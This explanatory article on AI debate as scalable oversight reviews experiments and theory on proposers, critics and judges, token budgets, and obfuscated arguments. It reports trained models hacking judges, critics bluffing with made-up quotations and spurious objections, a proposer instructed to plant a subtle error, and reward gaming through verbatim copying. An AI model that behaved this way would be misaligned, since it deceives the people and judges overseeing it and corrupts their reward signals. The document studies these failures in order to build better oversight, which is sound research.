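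Changing the limit between 50 and 150 words made little difference. There was no run between 150 words and no limit, so the results don't show where the limit stops working. With one run at each setting, a small effect of length could also be missed because of ordinary variation between runs.

The word limit did not make the critic honest. Late in training, the critic mainly either pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

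The judge's instructions made criticism of the skipped steps more effective by telling the judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. But proposer accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a judge that followed this rule exactly would reject some correct answers, and the coefficient would count those rejections as errors.

### What fits into a hundred words

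The published debate in which a short critique worked is about a math problem with three positive numbers x, y and z. The sum of the ratios x/y, y/z and z/x and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8, and the problem asks for the smallest possible product of the two sums. If E is the sum of the three ratios, the product is E(8 − E), which gets smaller as E moves away from 4.

The proposer showed that E must be at least 3.62 and calculated that the product there is about 15.86. The critic correctly replied, in fewer than 100 words, that E can't equal 3.62 because the cubic equation that the three ratios must satisfy has only one real solution at that value. The product's true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, at E = 3.81.

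The judge tried several ways of finding the minimum and failed, but it confirmed the critic's point and rejected the answer. In this respect debate worked as intended, because a judge that could not solve the problem only had to check one claim. However, Kenton and colleagues note that a solution can contain a mistake and still have the right final answer, so a judge that has confirmed a mistake may still have to solve the problem.

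The word limit would make it harder to explain flaws that need more space, such as a conflict between two distant steps in a long argument. It also favours critiques that assert a flaw over those that demonstrate it, because assertions take fewer words. A judge that can work through the mathematics may work out the demonstration itself, but a judge that can't has only the assertion to go on.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that critics need more words than their limit allowed. They would like to find rules or judges strong enough to allow longer critiques without encouraging judge hacking.

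Restricting the form of a model's output can also backfire by pushing the model from one way of gaming its reward to another. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with rewards based on easily computed measures of the qualities that AI judges look for. The models learned to copy text from the documents. A formatting penalty meant to discourage gaming raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for a different fix used alone.

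Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues restricted the proposer instead of the critic. They had a lone proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, which they hoped the judge would find easier to check, and penalized it for breaking the format. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

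They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the proposer learned to exploit this even faster than in the baseline. Early debate runs that allowed a draw did no better than the baseline.

### Telling the critic to be honest

The two prompts for the critic differ most when it finds no mistake. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic's primary duty is to the truth, and it must confirm a correct solution. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, the critic must not suggest that the solution is correct, since it may have missed something, and must point the judge to the part that deserves the most attention.

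This second instruction gives the critic something truthful to write, which Arcadia's critic lacks when a program is correct. Both of Kenton and colleagues' prompts also ask for one mistake that changes the outcome, while Arcadia asks for up to three.

The critic ended up adversarial under both prompts. In one late debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, giving 64 and 1/4. The critic mislabeled a careful check of a special case as a contradiction. It declared the answer wrong, using the prompt's phrase "single, outcome-changing error". The judge went through the algebra step by step and rejected the objection.

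The judge's instructions say that the critic has to look for flaws even in correct solutions, and that persuasive language should not count. The first statement was untrue of the Honest Broker critic at the start of training and more or less true by the end. The instructions also gave the judge some reason to distrust the critic from the start of every debate. If earlier false objections do make a judge more suspicious, the effect might be smaller here because the judge was already somewhat suspicious.

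### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems to rely more on the debate. They tested this with the weakened judge, which could not reason in private and had to keep its response short. They compared a lone proposer, a proposer with a critic, and a debate in which the proposer also wrote a rebuttal.

The judge's coefficient held up best with the rebuttal and worst with no critic, and accuracy on new questions followed the same order. Accuracy under the weak judge with a rebuttal came close to accuracy under the normal judge with one critique. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, presumably because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts stable.

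This helps reconcile the result with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges that gained from debate in that experiment mostly did their own checking, as the normal judge did here. But it did not train the debaters either, and rebuttals may matter more once critics have learned to bluff.

Critics facing the weak judge often bluffed, making up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that it had misread the question. Their valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes. The proposer also resorted to rhetoric, using capital letters and accusing the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

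In one of these debates, the proposer correctly solved y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. As the Incentive-Aligned prompt suggests, the critic asked the judge to look closely at how the proposer had calculated the slope of a function. It did not claim an error. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer in four short sentences. The proposer could also have pointed out that the slope wasn't needed to find the answer.

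With a rebuttal, the weak judge's coefficient started lower than the normal judge's did without one, but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the level. This makes sense if a poor but stable judge still rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones, because the proposer learns slowly but in the right direction. A judge that starts out better but declines quickly will begin to reward tricks with much of the training left.

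### Proposers told to deceive

Kenton and colleagues told a proposer to give wrong answers. Its prompt recommended solving the problem correctly in hidden reasoning, planning one subtle mistake and then presenting the result as a genuine solution, but the proposer was still bad at giving wrong answers early in training.

One question was to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its second through eighth roots, all rounded down, are all different. The proposer assumed that the rounded roots would be consecutive numbers and found no solution in the five cases it tried. It then answered 1024, which is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4096.

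The judge rejected this answer only after a long stretch of mistaken reasoning. It calculated the eighth root of 1024 as 1, which led to a contradiction. It then claimed to recognise the problem from a competition and declared 1024 correct. It found the repeated 2 only when it recalculated the root.

The lone proposer learned to ignore the instruction after about 20% of the training steps, then started hacking the judge as usual. Peak accuracy under each protocol was close to its level with the ordinary prompt, and debate again kept the judge's verdicts more stable. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. They did not test a habit of deception acquired in training, which is harder for a model to ignore than an instruction in a prompt.

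### Critics rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main experiment. To test whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers.

The experiments tested two rewards. The critic received one for correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong. It received the other when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well on new questions, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth.

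The critic could therefore tell correct from wrong solutions better than it could convey in its arguments. In the terms of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may well have had the necessary advantage over the judge, but the judge failed to use it. Kenton and colleagues suggest this could happen because the judge is too noisy to give a clear learning signal or because it sticks to its initial assessment.

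Noisy rewards and a judge that ignores the critiques would look similar in the learning curve but need different remedies. Suppose that the judge gives the correct verdict in 70% of its votes after an ordinary critique and 75% after a good one. With eight votes, each reward has a standard error of about 16 points, three times the difference. It would take about 80 critiques of each kind to show the difference clearly. More votes would reduce this noise, but they would not help with a judge that votes the same way whatever it reads, because then there is no difference to detect.

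A single vote can be very noisy. In its long evaluation of the answer 1024, this judge declared the answer correct partway through and could easily have stopped there. Stubbornness would also fit the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

To tell the two apart, researchers could take one solution, collect many votes after each of several critiques, and compare the average votes. If the averages hardly differ, the choice of critique has little effect on the judge. A critic's false objections would then have little effect too, so an experiment on Arcadia's conjecture could find no loss of trust simply because the judge never gave the critic much weight.

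### Private reasoning was always on

The three critiques that Kenton and colleagues published each make one point, with no false starts. Hidden reasoning could explain this, since it may let a critic drop failed attempts before anyone reads them, but the experiment can't show that it is the cause. The critics also had a word limit, an instruction to name only one mistake, and thousands of verdicts to learn from, any of which could have had the same effect.

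Every player in the reported runs reasoned in private, and Kenton and colleagues did not publish the length of that reasoning or whether it grew during training. They mention prompts for players without hidden reasoning, which differ only in the final instructions, but report no results from them. They switched off reasoning only for the judge, and they shortened its visible response at the same time, so the effect of reasoning alone is unclear.

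Switching off the critic's hidden reasoning while keeping the 100-word limit would not be a fair test either, because the critic would have almost no room to check anything. It might do worse because it had less computation, not because the judge saw its mistakes. A better comparison would have the critic write out all its reasoning followed by a short critique, then show one judge the whole text and another only the critique. The computation would be the same in both cases, so any difference in the judges' credences would come from what they read.

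## Extra tokens for the proposer, the judge or another round

Kenton and colleagues put no limit on how long either debater could reason, so their experiment can't show which debater needed the extra reasoning, which a developer paying for every token would want to know. Extra tokens could go to the proposer before it answers, to the critic, to the judge or to another round of argument. A proposer that thinks longer may write better solutions. Critiques, rebuttals and longer deliberation by the judge affect only which solution the judge prefers.

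An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a share p of the proposer's solutions is correct, and the judge scores a correct solution above a wrong one with probability q. If the proposer draws two solutions and keeps the one with the higher score, the kept solution is correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers two correct draws, and the second covers one correct and one wrong draw.

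| | p | q | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.30 | 0.40 | 30% | 26% |
| Proposer thinks longer, judge alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 35% |
| Judge reads a critique | 0.30 | 0.80 | 30% | 43% |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.80 | 40% | 54% |

A judge with q below 0.5 tends to prefer wrong solutions, so selection lowers accuracy. Longer thinking raises accuracy by ten points, but selection by the same judge then removes half of that gain. Thinking alone would have to raise p to 0.48 to match the critique.

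### The matched-token control

Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer working alone a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined, to match the tokens used in debate's extra rounds. It then used only the judge to choose among the proposer's new solutions.

The larger budget raised proposer accuracy in all three domains. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, accuracy still fell as selection became stronger (as in the second row of the table), and debate finished ahead. On miniF2F-Lean, the thinking proposer finished ahead. Arcadia found the same pattern when it averaged the results over three judges.

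The control matches the length of one debate, but Arcadia ran many debates about each solution. In the longest version, each solution had 50 critiques and 1,000 rebuttals, while the thinking proposer got one token budget per solution. If the average critique and the average rebuttal were each half as long as that budget, debate used about 525 times as many extra tokens as the thinking proposer.

According to *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), showing that a system of several models has an advantage requires a baseline that uses at least as many resources, while a baseline that uses no more is enough to rule an advantage out. By this rule, the Lean result is firmer, because the thinking proposer won with far fewer tokens. The results on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 show that debate beats thinking at equal transcript length, but not that it does so at equal total resource use.

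Arcadia could reply that a training run might use one critique per solution, which would make the token counts match, but the proposer's reward would then no longer be averaged over several critiques. The control therefore either leaves out most of debate's tokens or gives debate a more precise reward than it would have in training with one critique per solution.

### Does Lean need serial reasoning?

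Arcadia explains the exception by saying that Lean tasks seem "much more bottle-necked on serial thinking tokens". In serial reasoning, each step needs the result of the one before, so ten short attempts can't replace one long one. Lean proofs are serial because each command changes the goal that the next command has to work on, and a model that can't run Lean has to work out every intermediate goal itself.

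The prompts partly support this reading. Only the programming proposer was not told to reason step by step, so it should have gained the most from the thinking budget if any extra room to reason were enough. Instead, thinking beat debate on Lean, where the proposer could already reason in its visible output.

Debate may instead have done badly on Lean because the judge couldn't check the debaters' claims about lemmas. The harm done by the rebuttal fits this explanation, but the rebuttal can't be the whole reason debate did badly, because debate without it didn't beat the thinking proposer either.

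The Lean checker could separate the explanations because it can act as a perfect judge. Suppose a long chain of thought uses as many tokens as eight short attempts, and each short attempt has a one-in-eight chance of solving the problem. At least one of the eight would be correct 66% of the time, and the checker would find it. If the long chain succeeded more often than that, the problem would need serial reasoning. If it succeeded less often, the short attempts would already contain enough correct proofs, and the weak point in Arcadia's debates would be choosing among them. Arcadia has already graded 50 short attempts per question, so the test would mainly need the exact token counts.

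### When the judge reasons before answering

Arcadia let its judge on LiveCodeBench reason and took eight verdicts on each transcript. Proposer accuracy then rose considerably when there was no critic, but the results barely changed when there was a critique or a rebuttal. Optimising the critic still made no clear difference.

In the invented example, the judge's reasoning and the critique both raise q, and whichever is added second raises it by less. Arcadia concludes that the debate rounds, which a stronger model writes, give the weak judge more useful information than its own extra tokens do.

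The measured gain from judge reasoning without a critic may be an underestimate, because a solution judged alone gets only eight noisy votes, whereas a solution with critiques gets eight for each of its 50 critiques. Judge reasoning also takes the least compute without a critic. Judging 50 solutions needs 400 verdicts per question, whereas judging all 50,000 full debates would need 400,000.

This test bears indirectly on Arcadia's observation about false objections. If a judge loses trust in a critic because it can't check the critic's claims, reasoning should help it recognize the valid ones, and accuracy with a critic should rise, but it hardly did. False objections may have reduced accuracy only slightly on these questions, the judge may still have been unable to check the valid ones, or accuracy may already have been close to its limit. We can't tell which from this test, because it covered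 only ten questions and did not measure trust.

### Group discussions at equal budgets

Researchers have compared budgets more thoroughly in group discussions among models, where no weaker judge has to evaluate a stronger model and the measure is whether the group's final answer is correct.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one model and several kinds of group the same total budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. In the discussion version, two models answered and criticised each other's answers, then a final model call wrote the group's answer. In the independent version, several models answered separately and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two question sets.

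| Thinking-token budget | One model (%) | Discussion (%) | Independent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Discussion clearly beat the single model only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in either setup. The visible answers and critiques probably let the group reason further. The single model gained 12.8 points between 100 and 1,000 tokens and less than one point after that. Splitting a budget does the most harm when the budget is small, because each model has to stop before its reasoning helps.

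A budget is also only a maximum, and Gemini models working alone used much less visible reasoning than theirs allowed. On the harder question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in discussion and 41.9% alone at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the model working alone to analyse the question first raised its score to 45.5%. Arcadia's thinking proposers may also have used only part of their budget, which would make Arcadia's control weaker than it looks.

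Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that one model should do at least as well as a group. If Y is the correct answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that the group derives from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. However, this assumes that a model uses all of its context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words, a group that worked through the question in sequence beat the single model.

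The inequality also applies to a debate about a program, since an ideal reader could derive everything in the critique from the problem and the code. But a weak judge isn't an ideal reader, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same distinction, noting that the theorem concerns information and doesn't establish whether discussion or independent sampling works better for a model with limited computation.

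Independent sampling is a harder baseline to beat than a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat one quick answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the group lost its advantage when compared with several independent answers combined, usually by voting. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't represent the whole literature.

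Reading other models' messages also uses tokens. If K models discuss for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the discussion costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. Five models talking for three rounds make 15 calls, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment they used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. They scored 56.7% on a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, though the difference was within the margin of error. The discussion ended with all five models agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

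*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small models. Discussion beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks, but the advantage disappeared against a majority vote among nine independent answers. The models wrote about the same number of tokens in the discussion as in the vote, but discussion used 3.4 times as many in total because the models kept rereading the transcript.

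These results are a reason for caution about debate before a judge, but they don't settle its value. Voting needs answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It makes little sense for research reports, or for code, where two correct programs may share hardly a line. A critique can also show why a common answer is wrong, which may be why Arcadia's pooled critiques beat a simple vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expects communication to help when the participants hold different evidence, as in debates about passages that the judge can't read.

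### Another round

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why later rounds of group discussion add less. It models each participant as holding a belief about the correct answer and updating it after reading the others' answers. If the participant's own critical assessment of those answers carries no information about which is right, further rounds don't improve its expected belief. If the assessment does help, each round adds less than the one before because there is more accumulated evidence to outweigh. When the starting belief counts for as much as one round of evidence, the guaranteed gains from the first three rounds are in the ratio 6:4:3.

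The participants' answers also become more alike as they talk. For N participants whose answers have correlation ρ, the number of effectively independent votes is at most

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five participants whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.7 independent votes. More rounds can make the final vote less useful by raising this correlation, even if each participant improves a little.

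A debate judge's belief could change in the same way, but a rebuttal also gives the other side a chance to expose a false claim. An extra round is therefore most likely to help when the critic makes false claims and the judge can check the reply. Arcadia's control did not compare a rebuttal with the same number of tokens spent on a longer critique.

### Whether reasoning makes AI judges better

Most studies of reasoning judges have no debaters. The judge reads two responses and picks the better one, and the researchers compare its choice with a known label.

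Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems and used about 2.5 times the computation. Combining several quick verdicts took three times the computation and reached only 77.8%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the weakness of such juries to shared errors, which also limit what Arcadia gains from eight votes.

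How much reasoning helps a judge depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains in mathematics and coding. Gains were small for safety and knowledge questions, and reasoning sometimes made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Jayarao and colleagues' largest model did better on safety with a written checklist (95.3%) than with reasoning (87.7%). Debates on contested or policy questions may therefore gain less from a reasoning judge than Arcadia's programming problems suggest.

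More reasoning also matters less once a judge reasons at all. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found almost equal accuracy at default and low reasoning effort, 96.5% and 96.4%. On ambiguous cases, accuracy was 64.2% and 64.5%. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), models graded proofs with a correct solution for reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders 84.0% of the time at both its default and high reasoning settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. However, reasoning effort had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper model.

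Giving a judge something specific to check can help more than giving it more time to think. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge had to notice what AI-written clinical notes left out. A reasoning budget raised its score from 0.570 to 0.670 with the same prompt. A procedure that checked each fact in a separate call reached 0.786, while a reasoning judge with a similar list of facts reached 0.699. A good critique similarly directs the judge to one line of a program, which may be why Arcadia's reasoning judge gained little once it had a critic.

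Reasoning also seems to make judges harder to mislead. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the comparison. When told that 90% of people preferred one response, their largest model gave the same verdict 91.8% of the time with reasoning and 86.6% without it. When they made the worse response longer, reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%, so length still affected many verdicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found reasoning models less susceptible to such cues, although length and position still swayed them.

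The length of reasoning in a transcript is weaker evidence of reasoning's effect than an experiment that switches reasoning on and off. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that longer reasoning in Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with less biased estimates on eight of nine questions. But most of the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold they seemed biased against, so the first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

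None of these judges faced an opponent trained against it. A trained debater learns which arguments still persuade the judge, whereas an added sentence about popular opinion stays the same however the judge responds. A large reasoning budget does little to protect a judge if the proposer can persuade it not to use that budget, as the lone proposer did in the Google DeepMind experiment.

### What nobody has measured about the critic

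The table puts the debate results first and keeps the findings from other settings separate.

| Participant or turn | What more reasoning or text has done in debate experiments | Related evidence from outside debate | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Raised accuracy in three domains; beat debate only on Lean | Gains for one model flatten after 1,000 to 2,000 thinking tokens | A thinking proposer that also faces a critic; debate at equal total tokens |
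| Critic | No experiment has isolated the effect | None that transfers directly | Hidden reasoning on or off at a fixed visible length |
| Judge | Raised proposer accuracy on LiveCodeBench, mainly without a critic | Large gains in mathematics and code, small or negative ones elsewhere | Protection against trained debaters; the effect on trust after false objections |
| Rebuttal | Helped on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, hurt on Lean | Later rounds of discussion add less | The same tokens spent on a longer first critique |

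The false starts in Arcadia's transcripts suggest that hidden reasoning should matter most for the critic. But Arcadia, Wells and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues each used only one hidden-reasoning setting, and their experiments differ too much in other ways to compare.

A direct test could use Arcadia's solutions and judge, with every critique held to 150 words. One critic would write immediately, and others would first reason privately for up to 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. The experimenters would compare proposer accuracy, the judge's credence that wrong programs are correct, and the share of objections that are spurious. Private reasoning could help the critic find better objections or keep failed ones from the judge. Showing the reasoning to a second judge would separate these two effects.

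Cost is a much smaller obstacle here than in Arcadia's full experiment, because critiques accounted for roughly $24 of the $500 per question. If private reasoning made each critique ten times as expensive, 50 critiques of each solution would cost about $240 per question, and ten of each about $48. The experimenters could then give the same 4,000 tokens to the proposer instead and see which use leaves more correct solutions after selection.

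## Debates in which the honest side needs more computation

Theorists studied how to divide effort between proposer, critic and judge before anyone ran these experiments. Their results can show how much work an honest debater has to do before the judge can rely on the outcome. But because the theorists count steps of computation instead of tokens and study ideal debaters, the results can't predict how accurate a particular model will be. Their papers usually call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob.

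### A small judge and debaters without limits

Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if some program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Doubling the length might then multiply the work by four or eight. With exponential growth, each extra bit of input can double the work, so even moderately long inputs become impractical to solve.

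Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and worked out which yes-or-no questions it could settle with help. Alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If one model gives it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. Each further round of argument between two opposing debaters can extend this range. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

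One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is false, and she splits that one.

| Range | True count | Alice's claim | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | |
| 0–7 | 4 | 4 | |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | attacks |
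| 8–11 | 1 | 1 | |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | attacks |
| 12–13 | 1 | 1 | |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | attacks |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | attacks |

Alice's two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one half is false too. The judge only has to add a few small numbers and check whether 15 is prime.

A debate about how many primes are below 2²⁰⁰, a number with about 60 digits, takes 200 halvings, and the judge still tests only one number at the end. But Bob needs the true count of primes in each half to know which one to attack. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second.

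The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computation, so it doesn't account for how much the honest side needs. If Alice is honest but can't carry out the count, she has to estimate the total, and her estimate will almost certainly be slightly off. Once the ranges are small enough to count, Bob can expose the error as easily as if she had lied.

Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They took it to mean that the models' ability and training, rather than the judge's ability, could limit what debate achieves.

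### Arguments with an error nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and human judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but then found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might be an important limitation for both debate and amplification, a related method that breaks a hard question into easier ones.

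Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a number that is hard to factor. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice's claim is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, and RSA encryption depends on this.

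Alice divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob has to choose one range, and Alice divides it into ten narrower ones. After about 300 rounds they arrive at a single number. The judge does the division, finds that this number isn't a factor, and Alice wins. If Bob guesses in every round, his chance of ending at the real factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

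The judge could run the Miller–Rabin test itself in this example because the test is a well-understood procedure. However, the example stands in for cases in which a model has good reason to be confident but can't turn that confidence into steps the judge can follow. Bob can then only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob would say the same if the number were prime.

The two debates would also look alike to the judge. In both, Alice makes ten claims, Bob picks one, and the last number turns out not to be a factor. A judge that accepts every argument in which nobody has found an error will accept the false one, and a judge that rejects all such arguments will also reject the true one.

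Narrowing a dispute works well when the critic knows which claim to challenge next. In an example from the same paper, a critic claims that a function in a large software change returns the wrong value. The proposer traces the function, and the critic objects to one call to a library. The proposer appeals to the library's documentation, and the critic points out that the production system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. Unlike this critic, Bob in the factoring debate doesn't know which claim to challenge next.

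Nobody knows how often trained debaters would obfuscate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose without prompting in the 2020 experiments, and take this as a sign that training may lead to it. Irving has argued in an online discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight, with or without debate, were too underpowered to detect it. If he is right, the absence of obvious obfuscation from the 2026 transcripts is weak evidence that it is rare.

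### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by making one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do a feasible amount of work. The task is a procedure of T steps, which can be a plan in ordinary language, and some steps may call for human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step. The other debater, Bob, checks them and names one that is wrong, and the judge examines only that step.

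Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a procedure of T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, while the number of human judgements stays fixed as T grows. If the procedure has a million steps, the honest debater needs around 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation, because the honest debater can test each step separately and every step is small enough for it to test.

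The judge may also cross-examine a debater by questioning a fresh copy that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so a dishonest debater can't adjust its answer to whatever is in dispute.

Human judgements vary from person to person, so the paper includes a version in which Alice states probabilities. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study and says that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

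The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can be enormous. It depends on K, which measures how much the final answer changes when the human judgements change slightly. With K = 1, a one-point change in every judgement's probability moves the final probability by at most about a point. The published protocol then needs around 20 million votes on the disputed step, because it has to distinguish probabilities that differ by 1/600. The proof only requires that some fixed number works, so this figure doesn't estimate how many votes a practical version would need. But the number of votes also grows with the square of K, and once K reaches the square root of T, the protocol loses its advantage over checking every step.

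A more serious limit is the length of the arguments. The method covers only arguments that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a human-checkable version of an argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If the length of that version grew with the cube of the AI's reasoning, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Similarly, a programmer would have to document every part of a program thoroughly enough to answer any objection in advance. Letting Alice expand only the disputed parts removes this burden but brings back the factoring debate.

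### Estimating where the error might be

In the 2025 protocol, Bob is an estimator. He states how likely Alice's claims are to be true but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the main claim.
2. Alice says whether his number is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
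3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. If these new numbers disagree with Bob's earlier one in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap and he loses the same amount. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from the second step.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

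In the factoring debate, Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's main claim a probability of 0. When she presents ten ranges, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives every "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find a range for which 0.9 is a bad estimate. Bob says 0.99 in the next round and 0.999 in the one after, and on average Alice gains nothing from any of these estimates.

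Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of claims because separate probabilities for each claim could contradict his first answer. If he treated the ten claims as independent, each with a probability of 0.9, all ten would be true 35% of the time. Alice would then be rewarded for pointing out that he had called the main claim impossible.

The same tactic causes trouble when the number is prime and Alice is honest. A dishonest Bob can again say 0, then 0.9, then 0.99. These estimates are wrong by 100, 10 and 1 percentage points, so he moves from a lie to nearly the truth without ever contradicting himself by much.

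Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The table compares three kinds of argument, the last adapted from the paper's example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective.

| Condition for the conclusion | Error per subclaim that can overturn it | ρ | ρ⁴ |
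|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 subclaims are true | 10 points | 10 | 10,000 |
| All 60 subclaims are true | 1.7 points | 60 | about 13 million |
| Most of 60 studies agree, and 40 do | 25 points | 4 | 256 |

The protocol multiplies the available reward by ρ at each level to catch a Bob who retreats gradually. An honest Alice then earns more than a liar, but the difference becomes very small compared with the largest rewards in the game. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. The last column gives this number for four levels.

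Without stability, the protocol becomes less useful but stays safe. Bob can still beat a false argument, but an honest Alice may lose with a correct argument that depends on every step, as a mathematical proof does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might check the mathematical parts in Lean and use estimates only for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

Alice must also know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses. Irving stresses this condition because without it one could rewrite almost any problem mathematically so that it had plenty of independent evidence, and stability would follow automatically.

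According to a revision dated July 2026, an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

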